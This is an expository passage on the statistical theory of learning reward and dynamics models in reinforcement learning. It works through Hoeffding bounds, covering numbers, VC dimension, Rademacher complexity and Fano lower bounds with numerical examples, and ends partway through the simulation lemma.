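# How many samples are needed to learn reward and dynamics models in reinforcement learning: uniform convergence, covering numbers and the division of failure probability

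## The estimation problem: rewards, dynamics and guarantees that may fail

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, agents learn to act by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. It then receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to games, robots and power systems, and developers of large language models use it in the later stages of training.

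A model-based agent first uses data to estimate each action's reward and where the action leads, then plans as if those estimates were correct. For environments with finitely many states, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) report in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that this approach can match the smallest sample sizes possible for any algorithm, though it requires more memory and computation. The statistical problem in the first stage is to determine how many samples make the estimates good enough to plan with.

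### Episodes, layers and values

The usual mathematical description of the environment is the Markov decision process. In its episodic form the agent acts for a fixed number H of time steps, the horizon, and then starts again. Each time step h = 1, …, H is a layer. The process has S states, A actions, a probability distribution for the first state and, for each layer, two functions:

- the reward function rₕ(s, a), a number between 0 and 1, which is the average reward for taking action a in state s;
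- the transition function Pₕ(s′ | s, a), which is the probability that the next state is s′.

"Markov" means that both depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. An example is a robot on a floor of 250 squares. Its state is the square it stands on, its four actions are moves north, south, east and west, and an episode lasts 20 steps. The floor is slippery, so a move north sometimes leaves the robot where it was.

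A policy π is a rule that picks an action (or a probability distribution over actions) for each state and layer. Its value function is the expected reward from layer h to the end of the episode:

Vₕ^π(s) = E[ rₕ(sₕ, aₕ) + … + r_H(s_H, a_H) | sₕ = s ].

For a policy that picks action a in state s at layer h, the values satisfy a recursion,

Vₕ^π(s) = rₕ(s, a) + Σ_{s′} Pₕ(s′ | s, a) · Vₕ₊₁^π(s′),

which starts from zero after the last layer. Anyone who knows the reward and transition functions can therefore compute the value of any policy by working backwards from layer H, and can find the best policy by taking the best action at each step of the same calculation. An agent with estimates in place of the true functions runs the calculation on the estimates, and their errors pass into the values.

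A problem may use the same reward and transition functions at every layer, or each layer may have its own pair. The second case includes the first, and Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, note that it is often easier to analyse. They add that practitioners rarely use it, because policies and value functions then take about H times as much memory. Practitioners tend to include the time step in the state instead. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, do this formally by splitting the states into separate sets, one for each layer, so that the state determines h.

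If the robot's reward and dynamics functions vary by layer, 530 episodes yield 530 samples for each layer. If all layers share one pair of functions, the same episodes yield 10,600 samples for that pair, although samples from the same episode depend on one another. With separate functions, a proof must also guarantee the accuracy of 2H estimates at once (40 for the robot), any of which may fail.

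### Choosing a model from a function class

The robot has 250 × 4 = 1,000 state-action pairs, so it could keep a table of 1,000 rewards and 250,000 transition probabilities for each layer. A table does not work when the state is a camera image, because the agent may never see the same image twice. We can instead fix a function class F in advance, such as all linear functions of certain features or all functions that a neural network of a given shape can represent, and choose the function in F that best fits the data. A reward model is a function chosen this way to predict the reward of a state-action pair, and a dynamics model is one chosen to predict the next state or its probability distribution.

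Let x be a state-action pair and y the reward observed there. The squared loss of a candidate f on this sample is (f(x) − y)². Let L(f) be its expected loss over the distribution that generates the data, and L̂(f) its average loss on the n samples. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the candidate f̂ with the smallest L̂.

Squared loss suits noisy rewards. Let f\*(x) be the true average reward at x. Split f(x) − y into (f(x) − f\*(x)) + (f\*(x) − y) and square it. The cross term has mean zero, because f\*(x) is the mean of y at x, and what remains is

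L(f) = L(f\*) + E[ (f(x) − f\*(x))² ].

The expected loss is thus smallest at the truth, and the excess over that minimum equals the mean squared distance from the truth. This mean is over the pairs x that occur in the data, so a small excess loss does not limit the error on pairs that the data leave out.

This reasoning leads to a good reward model only if F contains f\* or something close to it. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) defines realizability for regression as the assumption that F contains f\* itself. Sun and colleagues use a class of complete models, each with a reward function and a transition function, and assume that the class contains the true pair. They concede that this can be much stronger than the corresponding assumption for methods that learn only values. If realizability fails, more data bring ERM closer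 to the best member of the class, but the gap between that member and the truth remains. A larger class reduces this approximation error but makes the best member harder to find from a given sample.

A dynamics model that predicts the next state as a list of numbers, such as a position and a speed, can use squared loss too. One that predicts a probability distribution needs a distance between distributions, usually total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For distributions p and q over a finite set, it equals ½ Σ |p(s′) − q(s′)|. If a move north succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot in place, but the model assigns these outcomes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.1. Some authors, including Sun and colleagues, drop the factor ½ and would write 0.2, so constants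 from different papers may not be directly comparable. Total variation distance is useful for planning because replacing one distribution with the other changes the expected value of any quantity between 0 and B by at most B times the distance.

Reward and dynamics can also form a single model. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses one conditional distribution m(r, s′ | s, a) from a finite class and measures error as squared total variation distance, averaged over the data. Many other texts assume that the agent already knows the rewards; *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) justifies this by calling unknown rewards "comparatively straightforward". That is true in the tabular case, where each state-action pair has one average reward but a whole distribution over next states. It is less clear with function classes,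 because the class of reward functions can be larger than the class of dynamics models.

### An error ε and a failure probability δ

Guarantees in this field share a form: given at least n(ε, δ) samples, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Leslie Valiant introduced the idea for classification in 1984 under the name "probably approximately correct" (PAC). According to Steier's *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Strehl, Li and Littman extended it to reinforcement learning, where the error is usually the gap in value between the learned policy and the best one. The same form applies to the error of a model.

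Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) explain in *Understanding Machine Learning* why neither the error tolerance ε nor the failure probability δ can be zero. A random sample may be unrepresentative by bad luck, for example if it consists of one state-action pair drawn over and over. This has positive probability for every sample size n, and δ allows for it. Even a representative sample misses fine detail because it is finite, and ε allows for the resulting error. For example, the average of 185 rewards that are each 0 or 1 is a multiple of 1/185, and most true averages are not.

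Hoeffding's inequality supplies the sample size for a single average. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent draws between a and b with mean μ, and let X̄ be their average. Then

P( |X̄ − μ| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp( −2nε² / (b − a)² ).

For rewards between 0 and 1, setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²),

with the natural logarithm. To estimate one average reward to within 0.1 with δ = 0.05, the robot needs log(40)/0.02 ≈ 184.4, that is, 185 samples. Accuracy is expensive: halving ε to 0.05 raises the number to 738. Confidence is cheap by comparison, and a δ one hundred times smaller takes only 415.

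Now let the robot estimate the average reward of all 1,000 state-action pairs, and ask that every estimate be within 0.1. The union bound states that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the probabilities of the separate failures. It is enough, then, to allow each estimate a failure probability of δ/1,000:

n ≥ log(2 · 1,000/δ) / (2ε²) = log(40,000)/0.02 ≈ 529.8.

The robot now needs 530 samples for each pair, up from 185. Making a thousand times as many estimates adds log(1,000)/0.02 ≈ 345 samples per estimate, and a million estimates would need 876 samples each. The union bound holds whether or not the failures are independent, but it can require more samples than necessary when they overlap.

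The logarithm comes from the exponential in Hoeffding's inequality. Krishnamurthy (2022) illustrates this in *Lecture 1* with a cruder bound that uses only the variance σ² and leads to n ≥ σ²/(δε²). A reward between 0 and 1 has variance at most ¼, so this bound requires a tolerable 500 samples for one average, but 500,000 for each of 1,000 averages.

### A function chosen by looking at the data

ERM uses the same data to estimate the average loss of every candidate function. With 1,000 candidates and losses between 0 and 1, 530 samples are enough for every L̂(f) to be within 0.1 of L(f) with probability at least 0.95. If the candidate were fixed before seeing the data, 185 samples would be enough. But ERM uses the data to choose the candidate, so the guarantee should cover all 1,000, even though the agent will use only one.

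Hoeffding's inequality applies to a function f fixed before the data arrive, because the losses of f on the n samples are then independent draws with mean L(f). It does not apply directly to f̂. Because f̂ depends on all n samples, its losses on them are no longer independent. They also tend to underestimate L(f̂), since ERM chose f̂ to make them low.

Suppose that every reward is 0 or 1 by the toss of a fair coin, and that the 1,000 candidates are arbitrary guesses of 0 or 1. Each candidate then has an expected loss of ½. The chance that a particular candidate has an average loss below 0.4 on 185 samples is about 1 in 400, but the chance that the best of the 1,000 does is about 9 in 10. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give an extreme example, in which a predictor memorises the label of every example in the data and outputs 0 everywhere else. Its average loss on the data is zero for every sample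 size, while its expected loss is ½.

Uniform convergence solves the problem by asking for more than seems necessary: L̂(f) must lie within ε of L(f) for every f in the class at the same time. Then it no longer matters how the data influenced the choice. For any f in F,

L(f̂) ≤ L̂(f̂) + ε ≤ L̂(f) + ε ≤ L(f) + 2ε.

The first and last steps use uniform convergence, and the middle step holds because f̂ has the smallest average loss. To keep the excess loss to at most 0.1, the agent needs ε = 0.05, which requires 2,120 samples for 1,000 candidates.

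That figure allows for noise and for a class that may not contain the truth. If the labels are 0 or 1 without noise and some candidate is always right, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David obtain a far smaller figure. A candidate that errs with probability above ε makes no mistake on n samples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ exp(−εn). By the union bound over the class F, n ≥ log(|F|/δ)/ε samples are then enough, where |F| is the number of candidates. For the same 1,000 candidates, error of 0.1 and δ, this is 100 samples.

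Both calculations require a list of candidates that is finite and fixed before the data arrive. Chen and colleagues require the value functions that they average over estimated transitions to be fixed in advance. An agent that plans with its estimates can easily violate this condition, because it computes new value functions from the same data. The finiteness condition excludes even the linear functions of one variable, since there are infinitely many of them. Covering numbers extend the argument to such classes by counting a finite set of representatives.

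### Three sources of data

Hoeffding's inequality also needs independent samples, and whether the agent has them depends on where the data come from.

With a simulator, also called a generative model, the agent can choose any state and action and receive a sampled next state and reward. The samples are independent by construction, and the agent decides how many to take at each state-action pair. The robot would only need to request 530 rewards at each of its 1,000 pairs, or 530,000 in total.

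Offline learning uses a fixed dataset collected by an earlier policy. Jamieson's *Lecture 3* lists reasons for accepting this restriction: experiments on intensive-care patients could harm them, robot time costs money, a bad financial trade is irreversible, and sometimes the environment that produced the data no longer exists. The simplest theory assumes that the state-action pairs are independent draws from one distribution, so the bounds above still hold, on average over that distribution. The difficulty is coverage, meaning how well the data represent the states and actions that a new policy would visit. If the robot never entered the east corridor under the old policy, a reward model can fit the data perfectly and be wrong about every square there. Planning makes this worse because, as Jamieson describes, a planner that maximises predicted value may route the agent through rarely visited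 states when a noisy estimate overstates their value.

In online learning, the agent gathers data through its own interaction. It must choose to visit the east corridor, and random wandering may take exponentially long to reach a distant part of a maze. Because each action depends on earlier observations, the samples are neither independent nor drawn from one distribution. For a function fixed in advance, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality can replace Hoeffding's inequality, since it assumes only that each error has mean zero given everything that came before. In the form that Chen and colleagues state, it gives a requirement of 738 samples in the example where Hoeffding's inequality gave 185.

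## Covering numbers and uniform convergence in statistics, 1959 to the 1990s

Linear functions with nearly equal parameters have nearly equal losses, so we can prove a result about this infinite class by checking a finite set of representatives and allowing a small error for the functions in between. The method of counting representatives predates its use in these proofs. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, it came from Andrei Kolmogorov's work on whether compositions of other functions can represent every function of three or more variables. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov (1959) set out the theory in 84 pages in *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces*.

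### Covers and packings

Given a distance between functions and a radius γ > 0, a γ-cover of a class F is a finite set of functions, called centres, such that every f in F lies within γ of some centre. The covering number N(γ) is the size of the smallest γ-cover. A γ-packing is a set of functions in F, any two of which lie more than γ apart, and the packing number M(γ) is the size of the largest γ-packing. Apart from details of definition, ε-entropy is the logarithm of the covering number and ε-capacity is the logarithm of the packing number.

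The two numbers control each other:

M(2γ) ≤ N(γ) ≤ M(γ).

The right-hand inequality holds because a largest γ-packing is also a γ-cover. If some function in F were more than γ from every member of the packing, it could be added to make a larger one. The left-hand inequality holds because two functions more than 2γ apart cannot both lie within γ of the same centre.

Packings make covering numbers easy to bound. Let the class consist of vectors θ in d dimensions with length at most 1. Around each member of a γ-packing, draw a ball of radius γ/2. These balls do not overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ/2. Comparing volumes gives

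N(γ) ≤ M(γ) ≤ (1 + 2/γ)^d.

Conversely, N(γ) balls of radius γ must cover the unit ball, so N(γ) ≥ (1/γ)^d. The logarithm of the covering number therefore grows in proportion to the number of parameters d, but only logarithmically in the accuracy 1/γ.

The covering number and the proof of uniform convergence both depend on the choice of distance. The sup distance is the largest difference |f(x) − g(x)| over all inputs x. The sample distance is the average of |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| over the inputs in the data. A cover in sup distance does not depend on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to its centres. A cover in sample distance can be far smaller, but it changes with the data, so the proof needs an extra step.

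### From a finite cover to the whole class

Suppose losses lie between 0 and B, and changing a prediction by some amount changes the loss by at most K times that amount. Proving the standard bound then takes four steps.

1. Cover F in sup distance at radius γ, with centres in F. There are N = N(γ) of them, up to the small difference between the best cover and one that uses only members of F.
2. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each centre g: the probability that |L̂(g) − L(g)| > t is at most 2 exp(−2nt²/B²).
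3. Take the union bound. All N centres are accurate to within t, except with probability at most 2N exp(−2nt²/B²).
4. Pay for the distance to the nearest centre. If g is within γ of f, replacing f with g changes the average loss by at most Kγ, and the expected loss by at most Kγ as well. Hence

|L̂(f) − L(f)| ≤ |L̂(f) − L̂(g)| + |L̂(g) − L(g)| + |L(g) − L(f)| ≤ 2Kγ + t.

To make the total at most ε, give half to each part: t = ε/2 and γ = ε/(4K). Setting the failure probability in step 3 equal to δ then yields

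n ≥ (2B²/ε²) · ( log N(ε/4K) + log(2/δ) ).

This is uniform convergence, so the same chain of inequalities for ERM applies as in the finite case, and the chosen f̂ has an expected loss at most 2ε above the smallest in the class. Compared with the finite case, log N replaces log |F|, and the constant is four times as large because only half of ε is left for sampling error.

### A reward model with 20 features

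Let φ(x) be a list of 20 features of the state-action pair x, with length at most 1. The candidate rewards are f(x) = ⟨θ, φ(x)⟩, the inner product of the features with a parameter vector θ of length at most 1. Predictions and observed rewards both lie in [−1, 1], so the squared loss lies between 0 and B = 4. Its slope is at most K = 4, because

|(f − y)² − (g − y)²| = |f − g| · |f + g − 2y| ≤ 4|f − g|.

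Take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The radius is γ = ε/16 = 0.00625. Parameter vectors within γ of each other give predictions within γ everywhere, so the volume bound applies:

log N ≤ 20 · log(1 + 2/0.00625) = 20 · log(321) ≈ 115.4.

The coefficient is 2 · 16/0.01 = 3,200, and log(2/δ) ≈ 3.7. The sample size is

n = 3,200 · (115.4 + 3.7) ≈ 381,000.

Almost all of this comes from the size of the class. Making δ a hundred times smaller adds about 14,700 samples, or 4%.

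These samples guarantee only that ERM's excess loss is at most 2ε = 0.2. Under realizability, the excess loss is the mean squared distance from the true reward function. If the features point equally often in all 20 directions, the true function has a mean square of at most 1/20, so a model that predicts zero everywhere already has an excess loss of at most 0.05. Guaranteeing an excess loss of at most 0.1 for ERM requires ε = 0.05 and about 1.7 million samples.

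Part of the bound's looseness comes from the even split between t and γ. The required sample size grows only logarithmically as γ shrinks, but it falls in proportion to 1/t² as t grows. With γ = ε/80, the error from step 4 falls to 0.01, t rises to 0.09, and the sample size drops to about 149,000. Even finer covers cannot reduce it below about 146,000.

The factor of 2 in the ERM guarantee is loose too. ERM needs a uniform bound in only one direction, to ensure that the expected loss of f̂ is not much higher than its empirical loss. The best function in the class is fixed before the data arrive, so a single application of Hoeffding's inequality shows that its empirical loss exceeds its expected loss by at most 0.009 with 381,000 samples. Dividing δ equally between the two failure events reduces the guaranteed excess loss from 0.2 to 0.109 at the same sample size.

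The calculation's bound of 115.4 on log N, the log covering number, is nearly exact. If the features can be any vector of length at most 1, the lower volume bound gives log N ≥ 20 · log(160) ≈ 101.5. Step 2 is much looser, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the losses and so allows for the worst variance that range permits.

### Slow and fast rates

Solving the sample-size formula for the error gives a bound proportional to √(log N / n). For a finite class F, Krishnamurthy proves that the excess loss of ERM is at most B√(2 log(2|F|/δ)/n). This slow rate comes from the random fluctuation of an average, whose standard deviation is σ/√n, and for some classes no method can improve on it.

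A class of two functions is enough to show this. Let F contain only the constants 1 and −1, and let each reward y be 1 or −1 with mean μ = 0.01. The constant 1 has the lower expected squared loss, by 4μ = 0.04. On each sample, the difference between the two losses is 4y, either 4 or −4. To pick the better model, a learner must detect the sign of a mean of 0.04 in noise with a standard deviation of about 4, which takes on the order of 1/μ² = 10,000 samples.

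Realizability rules this case out, because the true mean reward, 0.01, is not in the class. Suppose that F does contain the true function f\*. For a candidate f, let Z be its loss minus the loss of f\* on the same sample:

Z = (f(x) − y)² − (f\*(x) − y)² = (f(x) − f\*(x)) · (f(x) + f\*(x) − 2y).

The mean of Z is the excess loss D = E[(f(x) − f\*(x))²], by the earlier decomposition of squared loss. The second factor lies between −4 and 4, so the variance of Z is at most 16D. If a candidate is close to the truth, both its excess loss and the variance of Z are therefore small. In the two-constant example, by contrast, the excess could shrink while the variance stayed near 16.

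ERM chooses f over f\* only if the average of Z over the data is at most zero, which means that it falls short of its mean by D or more. The standard deviation of this average is at most 4√(D/n), so the shortfall amounts to at least √(nD)/4 standard deviations. That is improbable once D is well above 16/n. Bernstein's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that takes the variance into account, makes this precise: the probability is at most exp(−nD/38). For a finite class, the union bound then gives

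n ≥ (38/ε) · ( log |F| + log(1/δ) ),

where ε is now the excess loss itself. The excess falls as (log |F|)/n.

An infinite class again requires a cover. Take γ = ε/16 and let g be the centre nearest to f̂. Moving from f̂ to g changes both the average loss and the expected loss by at most ε/4. If f̂ has an excess D above ε, then g has an excess above 3ε/4, yet its average Z is at most ε/4. That average is thus below its mean by at least two thirds of the mean. Bernstein's inequality and the union bound over the centres give

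n ≥ (320/3ε) · ( log N(ε/16) + log(1/δ) ).

For the reward model with 20 features and δ = 0.05, the two arguments require these sample sizes:

| Guaranteed excess loss | Hoeffding, evenly split error | Bernstein, with realizability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 381,000 | 56,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 million | 126,000 |
| 0.01 | 229 million | 1.75 million |

Even the last column is far above the number of samples actually needed. When the inputs are fixed, the expected excess of least squares at those inputs is at most σ²d/n, where σ² is the largest noise variance. With σ² ≤ 1 and d = 20, 2,000 samples are therefore enough for an expected excess of at most 0.01. The last column is nearly 900 times larger, and the difference between bounding an average and giving a high-probability guarantee does not account for a gap of that size.

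Convexity can replace realizability in the variance argument. If F is convex and f̄ is its best member, the excess of any f over f̄ is at least E[(f(x) − f̄(x))²], so a small excess implies a small variance. Convexity holds for the linear class with parameter vectors of bounded length but not for the class of two constants.

### Counting patterns on the sample

Some very simple classes have no finite cover in sup distance at small radii. A threshold function on the real line equals 1 when x ≤ a and 0 otherwise. Any two different thresholds disagree by 1 somewhere, so no finite set covers the class at a radius below ½. Yet on n distinct data points, thresholds produce only n + 1 patterns of zeros and ones.

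Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, built a theory on counting such patterns. Bernoulli's theorem states that the relative frequency of one event converges to its probability. They asked when the relative frequencies of a whole class of events converge together, on the same sample. They had a draft of their results by July 1966 and announced them in 1968.

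Their growth function m(r) is the largest number of different subsets that the events in the class can pick out of r points. For a sample of size n ≥ 2/ε², they proved that

P( some event's frequency differs from its probability by more than ε ) ≤ 4 · m(2n) · exp(−ε²n/8).

The proof uses a second, imaginary sample of the same size. Suppose some event's frequency in the first sample differs from its probability by more than ε. By Chebyshev's inequality, the event's frequency in the second sample is within ε/2 of its probability at least half the time, and when it is, the two frequencies differ by more than ε/2. So the probability that the first sample has such an event is at most twice the probability that some event's frequencies in the two samples differ by more than ε/2.

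The disagreement between the two samples is easier to bound than the original error because it depends only on the 2n points in them. Once these points are fixed, they can be shuffled at random into two halves. The class picks out at most m(2n) distinct subsets of the points, however many events it contains. For each subset, the frequencies in the two halves differ by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2 exp(−ε²n/8), and a union bound over the subsets completes the proof. Shuffling is valid because the points are independent draws from one distribution, which data from an online learner are not.

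For thresholds, m(r) = r + 1. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 11,500 samples, whereas the sup distance gave no finite number. The bound is still loose. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved an inequality for thresholds alone, and Massart later sharpened its constant. With that constant, it requires only 185 samples, the same number that Hoeffding's inequality requires for a single average.

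The theorem is useful only if m(2n) grows more slowly than the exponential shrinks. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that either m(r) = 2^r for every r, or m(r) is bounded by the polynomial r^k + 1, where k is the first r at which m(r) falls below 2^r. The largest r with m(r) = 2^r later became known as the VC dimension. It is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, meaning that the class can pick out every subset of it. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they can include or exclude a single point but cannot pick out only the right-hand point of a pair.

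If the VC dimension is v, the pattern count m(r) is at most (er/v)^v for r ≥ v (Sauer's lemma), so the class behaves like a finite one whose log-size is about v log(2en/v). At the other extreme, the class of all open subsets of the interval from 0 to 1 shatters every finite set. For any sample from the uniform distribution, some open set of total length close to zero contains all the data points. Its frequency in the sample is 1 but its probability is nearly 0, so uniform convergence fails at every sample size. A predictor that memorises its data fails in the same way.

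Vapnik and Chervonenkis also found a necessary and sufficient condition for uniform convergence under a given distribution. Let H(n) be the expected base-2 logarithm of the number of subsets that the class picks out of a random sample of n points. Frequencies converge uniformly to probabilities if and only if H(n)/n tends to zero as n grows. Uniform convergence can therefore hold for a class with infinite VC dimension if the distribution seldom produces samples from which the class picks out exponentially many subsets.

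For learning without assumptions about the distribution, the VC dimension settles the matter. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* proves that a class of classifiers is learnable in Valiant's sense if and only if its VC dimension is finite. When some classifier in the class makes no errors, any learner that fits the data perfectly needs at most

max( (4/ε) log(2/δ), (8v/ε) log(13/ε) )

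samples. With base-2 logarithms, v = 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 11,200. The dependence on 1/ε instead of 1/ε² has the same origin as the fast rate for squared loss. A nearly perfect classifier makes few errors, so its average error varies little.

### From patterns to real-valued rewards

Most reward models output real numbers, so counting exact patterns on the data no longer helps: linear functions can take infinitely many values even at one point. In the 1980s, David Pollard combined the second sample with covers in sample distance, so that the covering number at a small radius replaces m(2n). David Haussler brought this work into learning theory.

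Five thresholds, placed so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the data lie at or below them, form a cover of all thresholds at radius 0.1 for any sample size n. Haussler proved that every class with finite VC dimension also has a cover whose size is bounded independently of n. His *Sphere Packing Numbers for Subsets of the Boolean n-Cube* (1991) shows that the packing number of a class with VC dimension v, at sample distance γ, is at most (c/γ)^v for a constant c. The best earlier bound was also independent of n but had an additional factor of log(1/γ) inside the power.

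Using sample distance makes the constants worse. For functions between 0 and B, the exponent is −ε²n/(128B²) in Pollard's bound and −ε²n/(2B²) in the four-step argument above. For the reward model with 20 features, and with the same volume bound for the cover, Pollard's bound requires about 30 million samples instead of 381,000. The simpler four-step argument is therefore better when a class has a small cover in sup distance.

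The pseudo-dimension extends the VC dimension to real-valued functions. It is the largest p for which there are points x₁, …, x_p and levels r₁, …, r_p such that, for every subset of the points, some f in the class satisfies f(xᵢ) > rᵢ exactly when xᵢ is in the subset. A linear class with d features has pseudo-dimension at most d, because its value vectors on d + 1 points lie in a d-dimensional subspace, and for any choice of levels, no such subspace contains vectors with every possible pattern of coordinates above and below the levels.

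A random experiment connects pseudo-dimension to packing numbers. Draw a point from the data distribution and a level uniformly from the range of the functions, which has length B. If two functions differ by more than γ on average, the level falls between them with probability at least γ/B. After about (B/γ) log M draws, most members of a packing of size M have their own patterns of aboves and belows. Sauer's lemma limits the number of such patterns, so it limits M. The result is

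M(γ) < 2 · ( (2eB/γ) · log(2eB/γ) )^p.

For the linear rewards, B = 2 and p = 20, so at γ = 0.00625 this bound gives log M < 190. The volume argument gave 115, but it used the limits on the lengths of θ and φ(x), while the pseudo-dimension bound requires only the range of the predictions.

### Random signs and nested covers

Rademacher complexity bypasses covers altogether. Give each data point a sign σᵢ, either 1 or −1 by the toss of a fair coin, and measure how well the best function in the class correlates with the signs:

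R(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

A class that can fit random signs can also fit noise in the rewards. The second-sample argument gives a bound based on this connection. Swapping a point between the two samples reverses the sign of its contribution to their difference, so the expected largest gap L(f) − L̂(f) is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses. Changing one data point moves the largest gap by at most B/n, so this gap is also close to its expectation with high probability.

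For linear rewards the calculation takes one line. The maximum of ⟨θ, Σ σᵢφ(xᵢ)⟩ over all θ of length at most 1 is the length of Σ σᵢφ(xᵢ), whose expected square is at most n. Therefore R(F) ≤ 1/√n, and passing to squared loss multiplies this by at most the slope, 4. With probability at least 1 − δ, all gaps in either direction are at most

8/√n + 4√( log(2/δ)/(2n) ).

Bringing this down to 0.1 with δ = 0.05 takes about 18,000 samples, a twentieth of the 381,000 from the covering argument. The bound does not depend on the number of features, so a thousand features would need the same 18,000 samples, provided that φ(x) and θ still have length at most 1, whereas log N would be fifty times as large.

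Chaining keeps covering numbers but uses many radii at once. In the four-step argument a single radius has to serve both purposes: small enough to make step 4 cheap, and large enough to keep N down. *Lecture 14 Kolmogorov's chaining method. Dudley's entropy integral* builds a sequence of nested sets instead. The members of the j-th set lie more than 2⁻ʲ apart, and every function in the class lies within 2⁻ʲ of one of them. To reach f, start from the zero function and step to the nearest member of each successive set. The later steps are more numerous, but they are also shorter, so their averages fluctuate less. Applying the union bound to the steps at each level and adding up the levels gives Dudley's entropy integral. For functions between −1 and 1, a common version is

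R(F) ≤ (12/√n) · ∫₀¹ √(log N(γ)) dγ.

The integral is named after Richard Dudley, who studied the limiting distribution of the errors as well as their size. In *Central Limit Theorems for Empirical Measures*, Dudley (1978) proved a central limit theorem that holds uniformly over a class of sets. The theorem holds if the class has finite VC dimension and meets some regularity conditions. It also holds under a limit on "metric entropy with inclusion", a forerunner of bracketing numbers that counts pairs of sets enclosing the members of the class from inside and outside.

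The benefit of chaining depends on how fast the covering number N(γ) grows as the radius γ shrinks. If log N(γ) = k log(1/γ), as for a class with k parameters, a single radius of 1/√n gives a bound of about √(k log n / n), and the chaining integral gives 10.6√(k/n). Chaining removes the logarithm of n, but √(log n) is only 5.3 when n is a trillion, so the single-radius bound is smaller at any realistic sample size. For functions of one variable with bounded slope, log N(γ) grows like 1/γ. The bound from the best single radius then falls as n^(−1/3), while the chaining bound falls as n^(−1/2). If log N(γ) is exactly 1/γ, both bounds are about 0.024 at a million samples, and at a billion the chaining bound is about a third of the single-radius bound.

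### A lower limit from packing

Rademacher complexity can remove the number of features from the bound, but for some classes the log N term is unavoidable, as a packing shows. A learner that accurately estimates every function in a packing can also tell the functions apart, and telling M functions apart requires log M units of information.

In the example of the robot with 1,000 state-action pairs, suppose each pair appears equally often in the data. At each pair the reward is 1 or −1, with a mean of either a or −a, for some a ≤ ½. There are 2^1,000 possible reward functions. By a standard result from coding theory, at least 2^125 of them can be chosen so that any two differ on at least 125 pairs. The mean squared distance between any two of these is therefore at least (125/1,000) · (2a)² = a²/2.

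Suppose that a learner's estimate has an excess loss below ε = a²/8. Its distance from the truth is then less than half the distance between any two members of the packing, so the nearest member is the true one. But a single reward carries little information about which member that is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how much one observation helps to distinguish two distributions, is at most 2.2a² between a reward with mean a and one with mean −a. Fano's inequality states that a learner who identifies the right member with probability at least 1 − δ must have collected at least (1 − δ) log M − log 2 units. Hence

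n ≥ ( (1 − δ) log M − log 2 ) / (17.6 ε).

The learner may use any method, including one that never forms a cover. The lower bound contains both log M and 1/ε, as does the upper bound for ERM. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is about 460 samples, and the finite-class upper bound with 2^1,000 candidates is 2.6 million. A direct calculation shows that deciding each sign by the majority of its rewards takes 40 to 50 samples per pair, or 40,000 to 50,000 in total, which is between the two bounds.

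The same construction fits inside the linear class, with one feature for each pair, but only if θ has length at most 1. This requires a ≤ 1/√d, so with 20 features the lower bound applies only to an excess of 1/160 or less. At coarser accuracy, the limit on the length of θ rules out such a packing, which is why a bound that does not depend on the number of features can hold there.

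## Finite state spaces: counting states and the simulation lemma, 1998 to 2020

When an agent plans with a learned model, the model's errors can distort the values it computes. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh bounded this distortion for finite state spaces in 1998. The journal version, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002), calls this result the simulation lemma. They used it to analyse E³ (Explicit Explore or Exploit), an algorithm that achieves near-optimal reward after a number of steps polynomial in the number of states. As far as they knew, all earlier guarantees for general Markov decision processes were asymptotic.

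E³ treats a state as "known" once it has tried every action there often enough, and it plans with a model of the known states only. Either some policy earns nearly the best possible reward without leaving them, or some policy has a good chance of reaching an unknown state soon. Exploration must end because there are finitely many states and each becomes known only once.

For rewards between 0 and 1, averaged over H steps, the simulation lemma requires every transition probability to be accurate to within about (ε/(SH))². The square comes from rare transitions, where a small absolute error can be a large relative one. The proof sets aside all paths that use a transition with probability below some β, which together have probability at most βSH. On the other paths, an absolute error of α is a relative error of at most α/β per step. Balancing the two losses gives β = √α, so α must be about the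 square of ε/(SH). Estimating a probability to within α takes about 1/α² samples, so "often enough" means about (SH/ε)⁴ visits per state. Doubling the number of states multiplies this by 16.

### The simulation lemma for a finite horizon

In *Exploration in Metric State Spaces*, Kakade, Kearns and Langford (2003) removed the number of states from the lemma by measuring the error of each row Pₕ(· | s, a) as a whole instead of entry by entry. The version below does the same for total reward over H layers.

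Suppose that for every state, action and layer, the learned reward r̂ₕ is within ε_r of the truth, and the learned row P̂ₕ is within total variation distance ε_P of the true row. Fix a policy, and let V be its true value and V̂ its value in the model. If the policy takes action a in state s, subtracting one value recursion from the other gives

V̂ₕ(s) − Vₕ(s) = [ r̂ₕ(s, a) − rₕ(s, a) ] + Σ_{s′} (P̂ₕ − Pₕ)(s′ | s, a) · Vₕ₊₁(s′) + Σ_{s′} P̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) · [ V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) − Vₕ₊₁(s′) ].

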